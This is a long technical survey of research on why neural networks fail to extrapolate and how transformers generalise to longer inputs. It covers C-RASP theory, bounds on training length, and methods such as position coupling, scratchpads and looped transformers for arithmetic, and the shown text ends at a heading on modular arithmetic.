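In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved, without assumptions about training, that any ReLU network of fixed size approaches a straight line as its input moves away from zero in any direction. They also proved that any network with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, approaches a constant. A sine wave does neither, so no setting of the weights can make such a network follow one indefinitely. Their networks with 512 hidden units, trained on inputs between −5 and 5, behaved this way outside that range.

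The remainder when x is divided by m is also a periodic function of x. A ReLU network that receives x as a single number therefore can't give correct remainders for all x, however it is trained. The networks in the earlier examples of modular arithmetic avoid this obstacle because they receive digits or a list of zeros and ones.

Ziyin and colleagues proposed replacing ReLU with a function called Snake, x + sin²(x). They proved that a wide enough network with one hidden layer of Snake units can match any well-behaved periodic function over the whole number line. In their demonstration, the network continued a sine wave at the right frequency but a slightly wrong height. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the setup and found that training often drove the frequency of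 Snake networks as high as possible instead of to the right value. When the frequency was adjustable, the networks couldn't even learn the Snake function itself.

Dakhmouche and Gorji contrast neural networks with physical laws such as the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe both smooth and turbulent flow. A network trained only on smooth flow is very inaccurate on turbulence. They attribute the difference to the variety of a model's building blocks, and tested this by combining subnetworks of different depths. Compared with a standard network, the average squared error outside the training range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic, but rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on tanh. The standard network did worse on the sine wave than always answering zero, which would give an error of at most 1 because the square of a sine is never above 1.

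They also prove that the outputs of tanh and sigmoid networks approach a constant exponentially fast. The proof concerns very large inputs, and its constants depend on the trained weights, so it doesn't establish how close to the training range the outputs flatten. The comparison with physics is also a little unfair, because physicists chose the terms of the Navier–Stokes equations with knowledge of how fluids behave. Xu and colleagues found that networks also extrapolate when the designer supplies the right terms.

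### Length complexity and a language for counting

When the inputs are strings of symbols, a perfect fit on short strings can settle the answers for all longer ones if the possible rules are limited enough that any two of them disagree on at least one of those short strings.

For a given language for writing rules and a maximum size c, the length complexity is the smallest N such that any two different rules of size at most c disagree on some string of at most N symbols. For example, the general rule for 0s followed by equally many 1s and the lookup rule that accepts only 01 and 0011 first disagree on 000111, so a training set needs a string of at least six symbols to distinguish them. If the training data contain every string up to length N with its right answer, only one rule of size at most c can fit the data, and a learner that finds it will be right at every length.

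The relevant rules are those a transformer can follow. RASP is a programming language designed to express what transformers compute, and Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to inputs longer than those they were trained on when the task has a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. Researchers never fully formalised RASP-L, which made the conjecture hard to prove, and most of the theory now uses a small counting language called C-RASP.

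A C-RASP program runs at each position of a string. It can check which symbol is there, count how many positions so far meet some condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false results with "and" and "not". It accepts the string if its final line is true at the last position. To test whether a string has more a's than b's, a program compares the two counts. If a is an opening bracket and b is a closing one, a program can test whether the brackets balance and are nested at most four deep. It checks that the number of a's minus the number of b's stays between 0 and 4 at every position and is 0 at the end. This program has depth two because it uses the counts of a's and b's to find the positions where the difference is out of range, then counts those positions to check that there are none. Counting suits transformers because a layer that attends equally to all positions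 computes an average, which is a count divided by the length.

### The guarantee in the limit

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each n, the learner picks a transformer that is nearly the simplest among those that can read n symbols and are right on every input of up to n/2 symbols. Complexity here is the sum of the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty on attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program computes the task, then from some n onwards the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n symbols, twice the length it was fitted on.

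The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many possible algorithms, and each wrong one fails at some finite input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure of every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain. The proof gives no way to calculate how long the training inputs must be. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a later variant, C\*-RASP, with the same type of guarantee for a vocabulary that grows with the inputs.

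Huang and colleagues prove that some tasks are outside the language, including parity (deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's), copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers. Their argument for copying splits an input of 2N symbols between two people, Alice and Bob. For any task within the theory, a message of about log N bits from Alice about the first half is enough for Bob to work out everything the transformer computes in the second half. But to copy an arbitrary string, Bob would need the whole first half, which doesn't fit in a message that short.

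They checked the predictions by training transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols. They chose network sizes and training settings partly by performance at lengths up to 100, so only the results at lengths 101 to 150 are independent of those choices. An answer counted only if it was right at every step. Of 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise), they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The transformers succeeded at the longer lengths on the 13 and failed on the other four. The theorem predicts only the successes. A learner could still double its range on a task that has no C-RASP program, so much of the evidence that transformers fail on such tasks comes from the experiments.

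### How long is long enough?

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first bounds on how long the training strings must be for transformers of the type Huang and colleagues studied to generalise to longer strings. They replace a long string with a short one that gives nearly the same output. For example, if a one-layer transformer's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols, a string of a million symbols, 37% of them 1s, will produce about the same output as a string of a hundred symbols with the same proportion. So if a learned transformer agrees with the true function on all short strings, it must nearly agree on long ones too.

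For one layer and finite precision, a training length of the following order is enough to keep the error at every length to about ε:

N ≈ max{ 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε² }

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the positional encoding, |Σ| is the number of symbols in the vocabulary, and τ is how far back the transformer can use relative position. Halving the permitted error quadruples the second term. For two layers, the bound also grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

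In the experiments, the test error levelled off as the test strings got longer, and at a lower value when the training strings were longer. When the task was to average the symbols at every p-th position, the final error rose with p, as the bound suggests. Izzo and colleagues also point out a case where no bound is possible. If the short strings use one set of symbols and the long strings another, with the change at some arbitrary length, no amount of training below that length will help. This is close to Kripke's example.

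### No computable bound from depth two

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no similar computable bound exists for all C-RASP programs, or even for all those of depth two.

The proof starts from a connection that Chen, Ma and Li had established. If someone could calculate the length complexity, a computer could decide whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they accept exactly the same strings, by running both on every string up to that length. So if no method can decide equivalence, no method can calculate a bound on the length.

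To show that equivalence is undecidable, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues turned equations into programs. The unknowns are whole numbers, and the number of times a letter occurs in the string represents its value. Addition is easy, because a program can check that the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's. Multiplication takes a more elaborate layout. With capital letters for a second set of symbols, the string for 2 × 3 = 6 is

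xx zzy ZZY zzy ZZY zzy ZZY

which has two x's, three y's and six z's. The program can't measure a block directly, but it can compare running totals. At each y, the number of z's so far must exceed the number of Z's by the number of x's, and at each Y, the z's and Z's must be equal. This forces every block to contain as many z's as there are x's.

One can combine such pieces into a C-RASP program that accepts exactly the strings encoding whole-number solutions to any given polynomial equation. The program rejects every string exactly when the equation has no such solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which is Hilbert's tenth problem. So no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program is equivalent to one that rejects everything.

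The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with positive y is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program for this equation rejects every string of fewer than a billion symbols, so those strings can't distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. Other equations have even larger smallest solutions, and no computable function of the program's size bounds them all.

This doesn't contradict the earlier bounds, which cover narrower classes. The two-layer programs of Chen, Ma and Li can't use constants such as the 4 in the bracket example or recognise brackets nested to a limited depth. The outputs of Izzo and colleagues' two-layer transformers change smoothly, but comparing two counts requires a sudden jump. The result also concerns the worst program of a given size, and short strings are enough for many tasks, including comparing the number of a's with the number of b's.

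### Fixed precision

Real computers round numbers to a fixed number of bits. If a transformer rounds even inside its attention calculation, it can count up to some limit but can't compare two arbitrarily large counts. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that the length complexity for these fixed-precision transformers is exponential in the transformer's size.

The upper bound also comes from deciding equivalence. One can rewrite a program of this restricted kind as a formula about what came earlier in the string. For instance, "at least three a's" becomes "an a, with another a before it, and another before that". The formula may be exponentially longer than the program, but if it accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most polynomial in the formula's length. To compare two programs, one builds a third that accepts exactly the strings on which they disagree, and then only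 has to search up to that length for a string it accepts.

The exponential can't be improved in the worst case, for a reason that resembles quus. The program "exactly 1,000,000 a's" is short, since a million takes only 20 binary digits, but it gives the same answers as "exactly 1,000,001 a's" on every string of a's shorter than a million symbols.

If the strings have to be exponentially long, collecting all of them would take a doubly exponential number of examples. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to a single exponential. It showed that whenever two such programs disagree, they disagree on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a, repeated a million times", and there are far fewer strings of that kind.

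This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the theory. For any fixed k, a C-RASP program exists for strings with an even number of a's and at most k of them, so the guarantee in the limit applies. Yet transformers fail to generalise to longer strings even at k = 50. The program for this task grows roughly with some power of k, which allows the required number of examples to be exponential in k. To check that a string has more than k a's, a program only needs to store k itself, and the bound on the examples is polynomial in k. In the experiments, transformers generalised much better on this counting task. Because the bounds are upper limits, they show that the failure on the parity task is compatible with the theory, but not that the task really needs so many examples.

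### A few long strings against many short ones

These results all concern the length of the training strings and assume that the learner sees every string it needs, but a real training set is a random sample. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) bounds the error in terms of both the number of strings and their length, for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings.

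For fixed-precision transformers of given sizes, there is a threshold length C such that any two that agree on every string of up to C symbols agree on all strings. This is because such a transformer passes through a limited number of stages as it reads a string and never returns to an earlier one. For example, once an "a" has occurred, that remains true however the string continues. A string of C symbols is long enough to pass through all the stages.

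A random string of C symbols will rarely do so, however. With an alphabet of s equally likely symbols, each new symbol may have only a 1/s chance of moving the transformer on to its next stage. The chance that a string of K symbols gets through all the stages is therefore at least a(K), the probability of C or more successes in K independent tries with success chance 1/s. For N training strings of up to K symbols, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate at any greater length is at most

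ρB / (N · a(K))

where ρ = s/(s − 1), and B grows with the size of the transformers and with the certainty required. In effect, N · a(K) is the number of training strings that carry information about long inputs.

Suppose there are two symbols, the threshold C is 10, and the error target is such that 10,000 informative strings are enough. The formula then requires the following:

| Training length K | a(K) | Strings needed | Total symbols |
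|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10 | 0.001 | 10,240,000 | 102,400,000 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 17,000 | 340,000 |
| 30 | 0.979 | 10,200 | 307,000 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 10,000 | 400,000 |

Doubling the string length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of strings by a factor of about 600 and the total text by a factor of about 300. Beyond a length of 30, there is almost no further reduction, and the longer strings start to add more text than they remove.

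One of the paper's test tasks shows the same effect without the formula. The transformer has to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared in a string. If the letters are equally likely, a random string of 15 contains all of them about three times in a million, while a string of 75 does so 92% of the time. So 1.5 million symbols could make up 100,000 strings of 15 letters, probably with no positive examples, or 20,000 strings of 75 letters, with about 18,000 positive examples.

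Henry and colleagues trained transformers on this task and two others, then tested them at five times the training length. Longer training strings could greatly reduce the number needed, and harder versions of each task needed both more strings and longer ones. They kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly, since the theorem assumes this, so the results don't show how often training succeeds. They also prove that for some tasks the error matches the formula up to a constant factor, so the trade-off isn't just a product of a loose bound. The constants depend on how many different values the computer's number format can represent, and for ordinary formats they are far too large to be useful for choosing how many strings to train on.

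### From the theorems to a trained network

The idealised learners fit their data perfectly, and several fit every string up to some length. There are more than two quadrillion strings of up to 50 a's and b's, so no one has trained a network on all of them. Henry and colleagues require only a random sample, but their learner must still get every example in it right.

Huang and colleagues also limit their theorems to transformers with learned absolute positional encodings or no positional encodings, and leave other schemes for future work.

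The biggest omission from these theorems is gradient descent. The learner of Huang and colleagues searches all transformers for one of the simplest that fits the data. One of the learners that Henry and colleagues analyse draws random weights until a setting fits, which favours functions that many settings produce. They call this an imperfect stand-in for real training. A theorem of this kind gives one answer per task, but only some of the runs described earlier generalised to longer inputs, even though all used identical data and had different random starts. The Snake networks could represent the right function but did not learn it.

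Training is unlikely to do better in the worst case than these learners, which have every advantage. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues offer this as one reason why length generalisation in practice is always partial. In controlled experiments, transformers have generalised from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, but their accuracy eventually falls as inputs get longer. Addition is harder still, because its usual written form lies outside the tasks covered by Huang and colleagues' guarantees. The fixes researchers have found for it mostly change the format or the positional encoding.

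## Why do networks that add short numbers fail on longer ones, and what repairs it?

To add two numbers, a network has to match the digits that belong in the same column and carry from each column to the next. Transformers trained on short sums often fail to match the digits correctly as soon as the numbers get longer, and most repairs work by marking the columns.

### One sum at two lengths

The sum 653 + 49 = 702 can be written with leading zeros as 653+049=0702. Counted from the left, the tens digits of the two numbers are tokens 2 and 6, and the tens digit of the answer is token 11. A network trained only on three-digit sums can get that digit right by always using the digits at positions 2 and 6, and the units digits next to them for the carry.

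Putting a 1 in front of the first number changes the sum to 1653+0049=01702. The tens digits are now at positions 3 and 8. Position 2 holds a hundreds digit and position 6 a thousands digit, so the old procedure, which adds the digits at positions 2 and 6, now adds digits from different columns. The answer's tens digit is at position 14, which never occurred in training.

Counting backwards from the answer doesn't help. In the shorter sum, the two tens digits are 9 and 5 places before the tens digit of the answer, but in the longer one they are 11 and 6 places before it. A network that looks back 9 and 5 places in the longer sum reads the plus sign and a units digit instead. Training on several lengths lets the network learn a different pair of distances for each, but doesn't train it on the distances that longer numbers need.

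Carrying is the other difficulty, because a network that writes the answer to the original sum from left to right must write the 7 before it reaches the two columns whose carries produce it. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit sums and tracked its progress on each part of the task. It learned the units digit fastest and learned most erratically on columns that both receive a carry and pass one on. Each of its attention heads, the parts that fetch information from other positions, concentrated on three neighbouring digits, which is too few to follow a long chain of carries, though the study didn't test longer numbers.

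Misaligning digits seems to cause more of the failures than carrying does. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits often picked digits next to the correct ones to add when given 11-digit sums. In the same study, mistakes were about equally common with and without a carry.

*Rational Transductors* (2026) attributes the failure to carrying instead. A standard transformer trained on 20-digit addition scored 0% at 100 digits, while a model with an added memory, updated at each step of the sequence, scored 100% at 1,000 digits. However, the transformer used learned markers for 5,000 positions, and 20-digit sums train only a small share of them. The untrained markers may have contributed to its failure as much as carrying did.

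### New positions or new distances?

A longer sum brings both new positions and new distances between related digits, and either could cause a failure. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated the two with a copying task. The input was always 256 tokens long, so every position occurred in training. The network had to remember the ten tokens just before a marker, placed somewhere in the input, and reproduce them after a second marker. In training, the delay between the markers was 15 to 25 tokens, and the test used shorter and longer delays. In a second version, the network had to copy only the even numbers.

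The comparison used three eight-layer transformers. One used RoPE, the usual encoding in large language models, which rotates each token's internal representation by an angle that depends on its position. Another used ALiBi, which weakens attention between tokens in proportion to their distance. The third had no positional encoding, but it could still learn something about order because each position in these transformers draws only on earlier ones, so later tokens have more to draw on.

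All three networks were accurate within the trained delays. Outside them, the network without a positional encoding usually did best and the one with RoPE did worst. No position was new, so unfamiliar distances alone are enough to cause failure. More variety in training helped. When Nevermann and Gros widened the trained delays from 0–5 to 0–50, accuracy beyond the range improved, but less than proportionally. They scored each token with the correct earlier tokens supplied, which is less strict than requiring the whole answer to match exactly.

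Positional encodings can still help networks do arithmetic. In the addition experiments in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, an elaborate encoding worked better than none. Addition requires a network to match two digits and a carry, whereas copying requires it to find only one earlier token at a time.

### Reversed digits and index hints

Before 2025, most repairs changed how the sum was written or how its positions were marked. The simplest was to write the answer backwards, so that 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653+49=207. Each digit of the answer then depends on two input digits and the carry from the column the network has just finished. But reversal doesn't show the network where those two digits are, and it doesn't necessarily make the network learn the units digit first, as in the school method. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the digits in their four-number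 sums, the transformers still learned the leading digits first.

Index hints help a network align digits by putting the same letter before digits with the same place value. The sum 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1, and the network can find the tens digits by the letter a. In training, the sequence of letters starts at a random point in a longer list, so short sums include letters that would otherwise appear only in longer ones.

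The 2024 robustness study combined reversed digits and index hints with an encoding called FIRE. When a token at position i draws on an earlier one at position j, FIRE adjusts the strength of the connection by a learned function of

log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c · max(L, i) + 1)

where c and L are learned constants. The distance i − j can't exceed i, so this fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is. The study also assigned randomly spaced position numbers in training, drawn from a range larger than the test would need. After training on up to 40 digits, the best of ten runs scored over 98% at 100 digits. The earlier methods it lists had extended the training length by half at most. Without index hints, none of the four encodings it compared generalised to longer sums.

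Those ten runs varied greatly in their success on longer sums, even though all of them were perfect on new sums of the trained lengths. The study then combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the training data. The ordering alone could make a large difference, although some starting weights did well with nearly any ordering. Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated during training, so the result could depend on when training stopped.

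Results for the two best-known later repairs were averages or medians over several runs. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), which trains on sizes 8 to 32 and tests up to 256, still scores each configuration by the longest range that any of five runs reached. This is a reasonable way to find out what an architecture can learn, but it doesn't show what a typical run will learn.

### Giving the columns their own markers

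Index hints double the length of the input, which can quadruple the compute needed for training, and the network must also output the hints in its answer. Two groups independently moved the same information into the positional encoding.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, called their version Abacus embeddings. They wrote every number with the units first and numbered its digits from the start, so all units digits share one marker, all tens digits share another, and so on. If the numbering always began at 1, a model trained on 20-digit numbers would never learn the marker for the fiftieth digit. They therefore began the numbering at a random point between 1 and 100 in training, and at 1 in testing.

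Transformers with Abacus embeddings, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. On sums beyond the training range, with neither number longer than 100 digits, a standard transformer with these embeddings averaged 92.9%, while a version that reused some of its layers and fed the original input back in at each layer averaged 99.1%. Results are means of three runs.

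Because of the random start, the test uses only positions that the network has trained on. With a 21-digit answer and a start of 100, training reaches marker 120, which covers every marker in a 100-digit sum. The test therefore measures whether the network can handle more columns at once than it did in training.

Marking each digit's column wasn't enough for harder tasks. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to 15 digits, and the networks were nearly perfect within that range but not beyond it. They also trained networks to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits. With Abacus embeddings, exact-match accuracy was 68.63% when the numbers grew to 30 digits, but only 9.67% when the list grew to 30 numbers. The embeddings mark a digit's place within its number but not the number's place in the list.

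Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, used nearly the same idea with the numbers padded to equal length and only the answer reversed. For 653 + 49, their markers could be as follows:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

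The tens digits 5, 4 and 0 all have the marker 7, and they would share a marker at any length. The starting number, here 6, is random in training.

Cho and colleagues counted a length as reached if the median exact-match accuracy over eight runs was above 95%. One-layer networks trained on up to 10 digits reached 70 digits, those trained on up to 20 reached 135, and those trained on up to 30 reached 200, the longest the set-up allowed. For each run, they chose the version of the network with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

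Cho and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions can add numbers whose length is exponential in the size of its token representation. A one-layer transformer with no positional information can't solve addition, because it treats the earlier tokens as an unordered collection and can't distinguish 12 from 21. Weights that solve the task also exist for deeper networks, but trained six-layer networks did slightly worse than shallower ones. Cho and colleagues suspect that the extra capacity makes shortcuts easier to learn.

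*Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) supports the view that alignment is the main obstacle. It trained a four-layer transformer to add and subtract numbers of up to 12 digits. With ordinary digit tokens, the network solved 92.5% of 12-digit problems and none of the longer ones. When it received the digits place by place, it solved 89.0% of 20-digit problems, although it still had to calculate the digits and carries itself. The paper's own number representation scored 92.5% at 20 digits. With 200 problems and a single run, the gap between 89.0% and 92.5% could easily be chance, so the improvement over ordinary digit tokens can be attributed to arranging the digits by place.

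### Scratchpads

Adding thirty numbers is harder to extend than adding two, because each column of the answer depends on thirty digits. A scratchpad is a written-out calculation that the network produces before its answer. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, had the network write a running total. For 57 + 48 + 96, the full sequence is

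057+048+096=000>750>501>102

For the sum 57 + 48 + 96, the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201 appear with their digits reversed. Each new total requires only the previous total and one more number, so each digit depends on two earlier digits and a carry, however many numbers are in the list. Every token has one marker for its column and another for its number's place in the list.

The networks were trained to add 2 to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each, then tested on every combination of count and length up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Over six runs, a two-layer network had a median score of at least 90.0% on every combination, and a six-layer one at least 67.8%. An answer counts as correct only if the whole scratchpad is right. For 30 numbers of 30 digits, the network has to write 1,023 tokens without a mistake, so a score of 90% means it gets about 99.99% of tokens right.

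Neither the scratchpad nor the column markers were enough alone. Without a scratchpad, accuracy outside the training range was close to zero even with column markers. With a scratchpad but either FIRE or no positional encoding, the networks could barely add 13 numbers of 12 digits. Attention patterns suggest this is because a network with FIRE and no scratchpad attended to every number in the list at once, while one with both a scratchpad and column markers attended to a fixed number of tokens.

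The same combination also helped networks multiply longer numbers than those they were trained on. The scratchpad first listed the product of one number with each digit of the other, then added those products, each shifted to its proper place. Each token had three markers. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, the networks multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only where the structure of the task is known, and that designing the scratchpad and markers relies heavily on intuition.

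### Repeating the same layers

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which introduced the language RASP-L, points out that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so can't directly carry out an arbitrary number of loop steps. A scratchpad allows more steps on longer problems by using more tokens, and a looped transformer does so by applying the same block of layers more times.

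Binary addition shows how this can work. Adding the columns of 11 and 01 without carrying gives 10, and writing the carries one place to the left also gives 10. Adding these two results in the same way gives 00 with carries of 100, and a third pass gives the answer, 100. Each pass repeats the same simple operation, so longer numbers only need more passes.

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a looped transformer on binary sums with fewer than 20 digits. They set the number of passes through its repeated block to the number of digits, so the same block had to produce correct answers after one pass, two passes and so on up to the longest training sum. They didn't reverse the digits, mark the columns or show any intermediate results. The network was almost perfect ten digits beyond its training range, where an ordinary transformer with twenty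 times as many layers as the looped block failed.

In the main test, Fan and colleagues again supplied the number of passes. They also tried stopping when the network was most confident in its output, which worked well on addition because the answer stayed the same for some passes after it was complete. The range is smaller than with position coupling, but the designers supplied much less.

### Recursive reasoning on graphs

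*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends looping to a task in which later values depend on earlier ones. A problem might set x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2 and x₈₈ = 6, then define x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂, x₉₁ = x₄₂ + x₈₈ and x₁₀₁ = x₂₃ × x₉₁, all modulo 23. The last value is 22 × 8 = 176, which is 15 modulo 23. Training problems had at most 32 variables, and test problems had up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every value was right.

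A transformer trained to write out its calculation was nearly perfect up to 32 variables but managed only about 40 before its accuracy fell rapidly. Altabaa and colleagues replaced the written calculation with repeated passes over the whole problem, the number of passes growing with the length of the longest chain of dependencies. They then added three further mechanisms:

- Supervision at every pass. After pass t, training penalised mistakes in any value that can be worked out in t steps. This steers the network towards solving one layer of the problem at a time.
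- Rounding between passes. The network converted its internal state into definite symbols, such as "variable x₂₃, value 22", and started the next pass from those, so small numerical errors couldn't build up.
- Practice with errors. In training, random values in the internal state were occasionally wrong, and the network had to correct them.

Looping with supervision outperformed written calculations, but its accuracy declined slowly as the problems grew. Rounding improved accuracy markedly, and adding error correction made the network nearly perfect at every size up to 128.

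These comparisons show fairly clearly what each mechanism contributed. They also show how much guidance the network had. The training targets specified the order in which to compute the values, and the designers drew variable names at random from the same list of 128 that the largest tests used, so no name in the tests was new to the network. The network still had to learn to look up the values it needed and to do arithmetic modulo 23.

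### Multiplication on a grid

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that multiplication is hard for transformers because of how researchers present it. When digits are written in a row, a carry from one end can affect the other. Wei arranged the problem on a grid whose cell (i, j) holds the product of the i-th binary digit of one number and the j-th binary digit of the other. The ones then slide diagonally into the first column, where each cell divides its value by 2, keeps the remainder and carries the rest to the next cell.

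For 3 × 3, the first column starts as 1, 1, 0, 0. It becomes 1, 2, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 2, 0, and finally 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary with the units first. Each step updates a cell using only its own value and those of its immediate neighbours.

Wei trained a network with 321 weights that repeatedly applies one local rule to every cell of a grid, so information can still travel far, but only one cell at a time. The network trained on numbers with 2 to 6 binary digits and scored 100% at every length tested, up to 4,096 digits. Each test above 16 digits used 50 pairs of numbers, and the largest problems took 4,106 steps.

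Much of the task is done before the network starts, because the grid already contains every product of two digits. The network also didn't have to discover a method, because Wei applied the correct rule to random intermediate grids and trained the network to reproduce the next grid. Under that rule, no cell holds a value above 3, whatever the length of the numbers. A cell in the first column depends on its own value, the value of the cell before it and one incoming digit, so there are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 cases to learn. The 4,096-digit test uses numbers far longer than those in training, but it adds no new cases to that list.

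The layout alone didn't guarantee success. Wei gave the same grids and training targets to five other designs, including transformers with and without RoPE. All five learned to predict a single step perfectly, but scored 0% beyond the training range when they applied that step repeatedly. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention spreading over the whole grid, which changes the learned step when the grid gets bigger.

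### A transformer that counts brackets

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built a transformer with only 280 trainable weights that evaluates Boolean expressions, which combine true (1) and false (0) with AND, OR and NOT. On each pass, it replaces every innermost bracketed expression with its value, which reduces the depth (the number of levels of brackets) by one. It stops when no brackets remain.

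To find the innermost brackets, the network adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one as it moves from left to right. It also counts from right to left with the signs swapped, and takes the larger count at each token. For ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), this gives:

| Token | ( | ( | 1 | OR | 0 | ) | AND | ( | NOT | 0 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
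| From the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| From the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Larger | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The highest number, 2, marks exactly (1 OR 0) and (NOT 0). The second count is needed because the first has already dropped at a closing bracket.

Attention then adds up the tokens within each of these groups, and a small network looks up the result. Order doesn't matter for AND and OR, so there are only eight cases. Both groups here equal 1, which leaves (1 AND 1) for the second pass. Ito and colleagues proved that with hand-picked weights this procedure is correct at any depth.

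They then trained the network from random weights on every Boolean expression of depth one and two. Nine of ten runs learned the task and scored 100% on 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30, the longest of which had 7,441 tokens. Larger versions of the same design, with 924 and 4,416 weights, did equally well on arithmetic modulo 10 and on nested list operations such as finding the maximum.

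Brackets alone don't make these tasks easy. Ito and colleagues gave the same fully bracketed expressions, and the right number of passes, to looped transformers like those Fan and colleagues had used. At depth 3, the runs that had mastered both training depths averaged 50% to 61% accuracy on Boolean expressions, where guessing gives 50%.

But the design depends on complete brackets. It can't evaluate 1 OR 0 AND 1, which requires knowing that AND comes first. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that their network counts brackets rather than inferring an expression's structure. They also note that it can't directly handle long addition, where each column may depend on a carry from the one before.

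### How much did the designers do?

An obvious objection to these results is that the designers built the answer into the architecture. A short program can evaluate brackets or add long numbers, so the success of a network that already contains most of that program is weak evidence that networks can discover rules. The usual reply is that training still has to find the remaining weights. In Ito and colleagues' work, these weights start out random, and the same design can learn three different tasks.

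Both points are right, and their weight depends on what was left to learn:

| Method | Supplied by the designers | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Abacus embeddings, position coupling | Which digits share a column | How to add and carry, and how to use the markers |
| Scratchpad with markers | Columns, order of steps, worked examples | How to carry out each step |
| Looped binary addition | Repetition and number of passes | The whole step |
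| Recursive reasoning on graphs | Repetition, order of computation, rounding | Looking up values, arithmetic modulo 23 |
| Grid multiplication | Products of digits, repetition, every correct next step | One local rule |
| Bracket counting | Counting, grouping, repetition, when to stop | Which tokens are brackets, which to combine, the table of results |

Of the 280 weights in the Boolean network, seven decide how each symbol affects the bracket count. Each of these can only be −1, 0 or 1, which allows 2,187 combinations, and training found the right one. Another 56 weights control attention, and the other 217 belong to the network that looks up the eight results. The network had to learn what OR means, because nothing in the design specifies it. But expressions of depth one and two already contain everything these weights need to represent. The network extends from depth 2 to depth 30 because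 of the counting and the repetition, which the designers fixed in advance. The same is true of Wei's extension from 6 binary digits to 4,096.

Success in the addition experiments depends more on training. Column markers show which digits belong together, but the network has to learn to use them, and its attention has to stay accurate over 200 columns after training on at most 30. The looped transformer of Fan and colleagues learned the most on its own and generalised the least far, to about ten digits beyond its training range. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but in these studies the networks that generalised furthest were usually those designed to have the least to learn.

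## Can a network calculate with a modulus it has never seen?

The sum 70 + 60 is 17 modulo 113 but 33 modulo 97. A network trained on only one modulus may learn a lot about it and still have no way to use another.

### Grokking at one modulus

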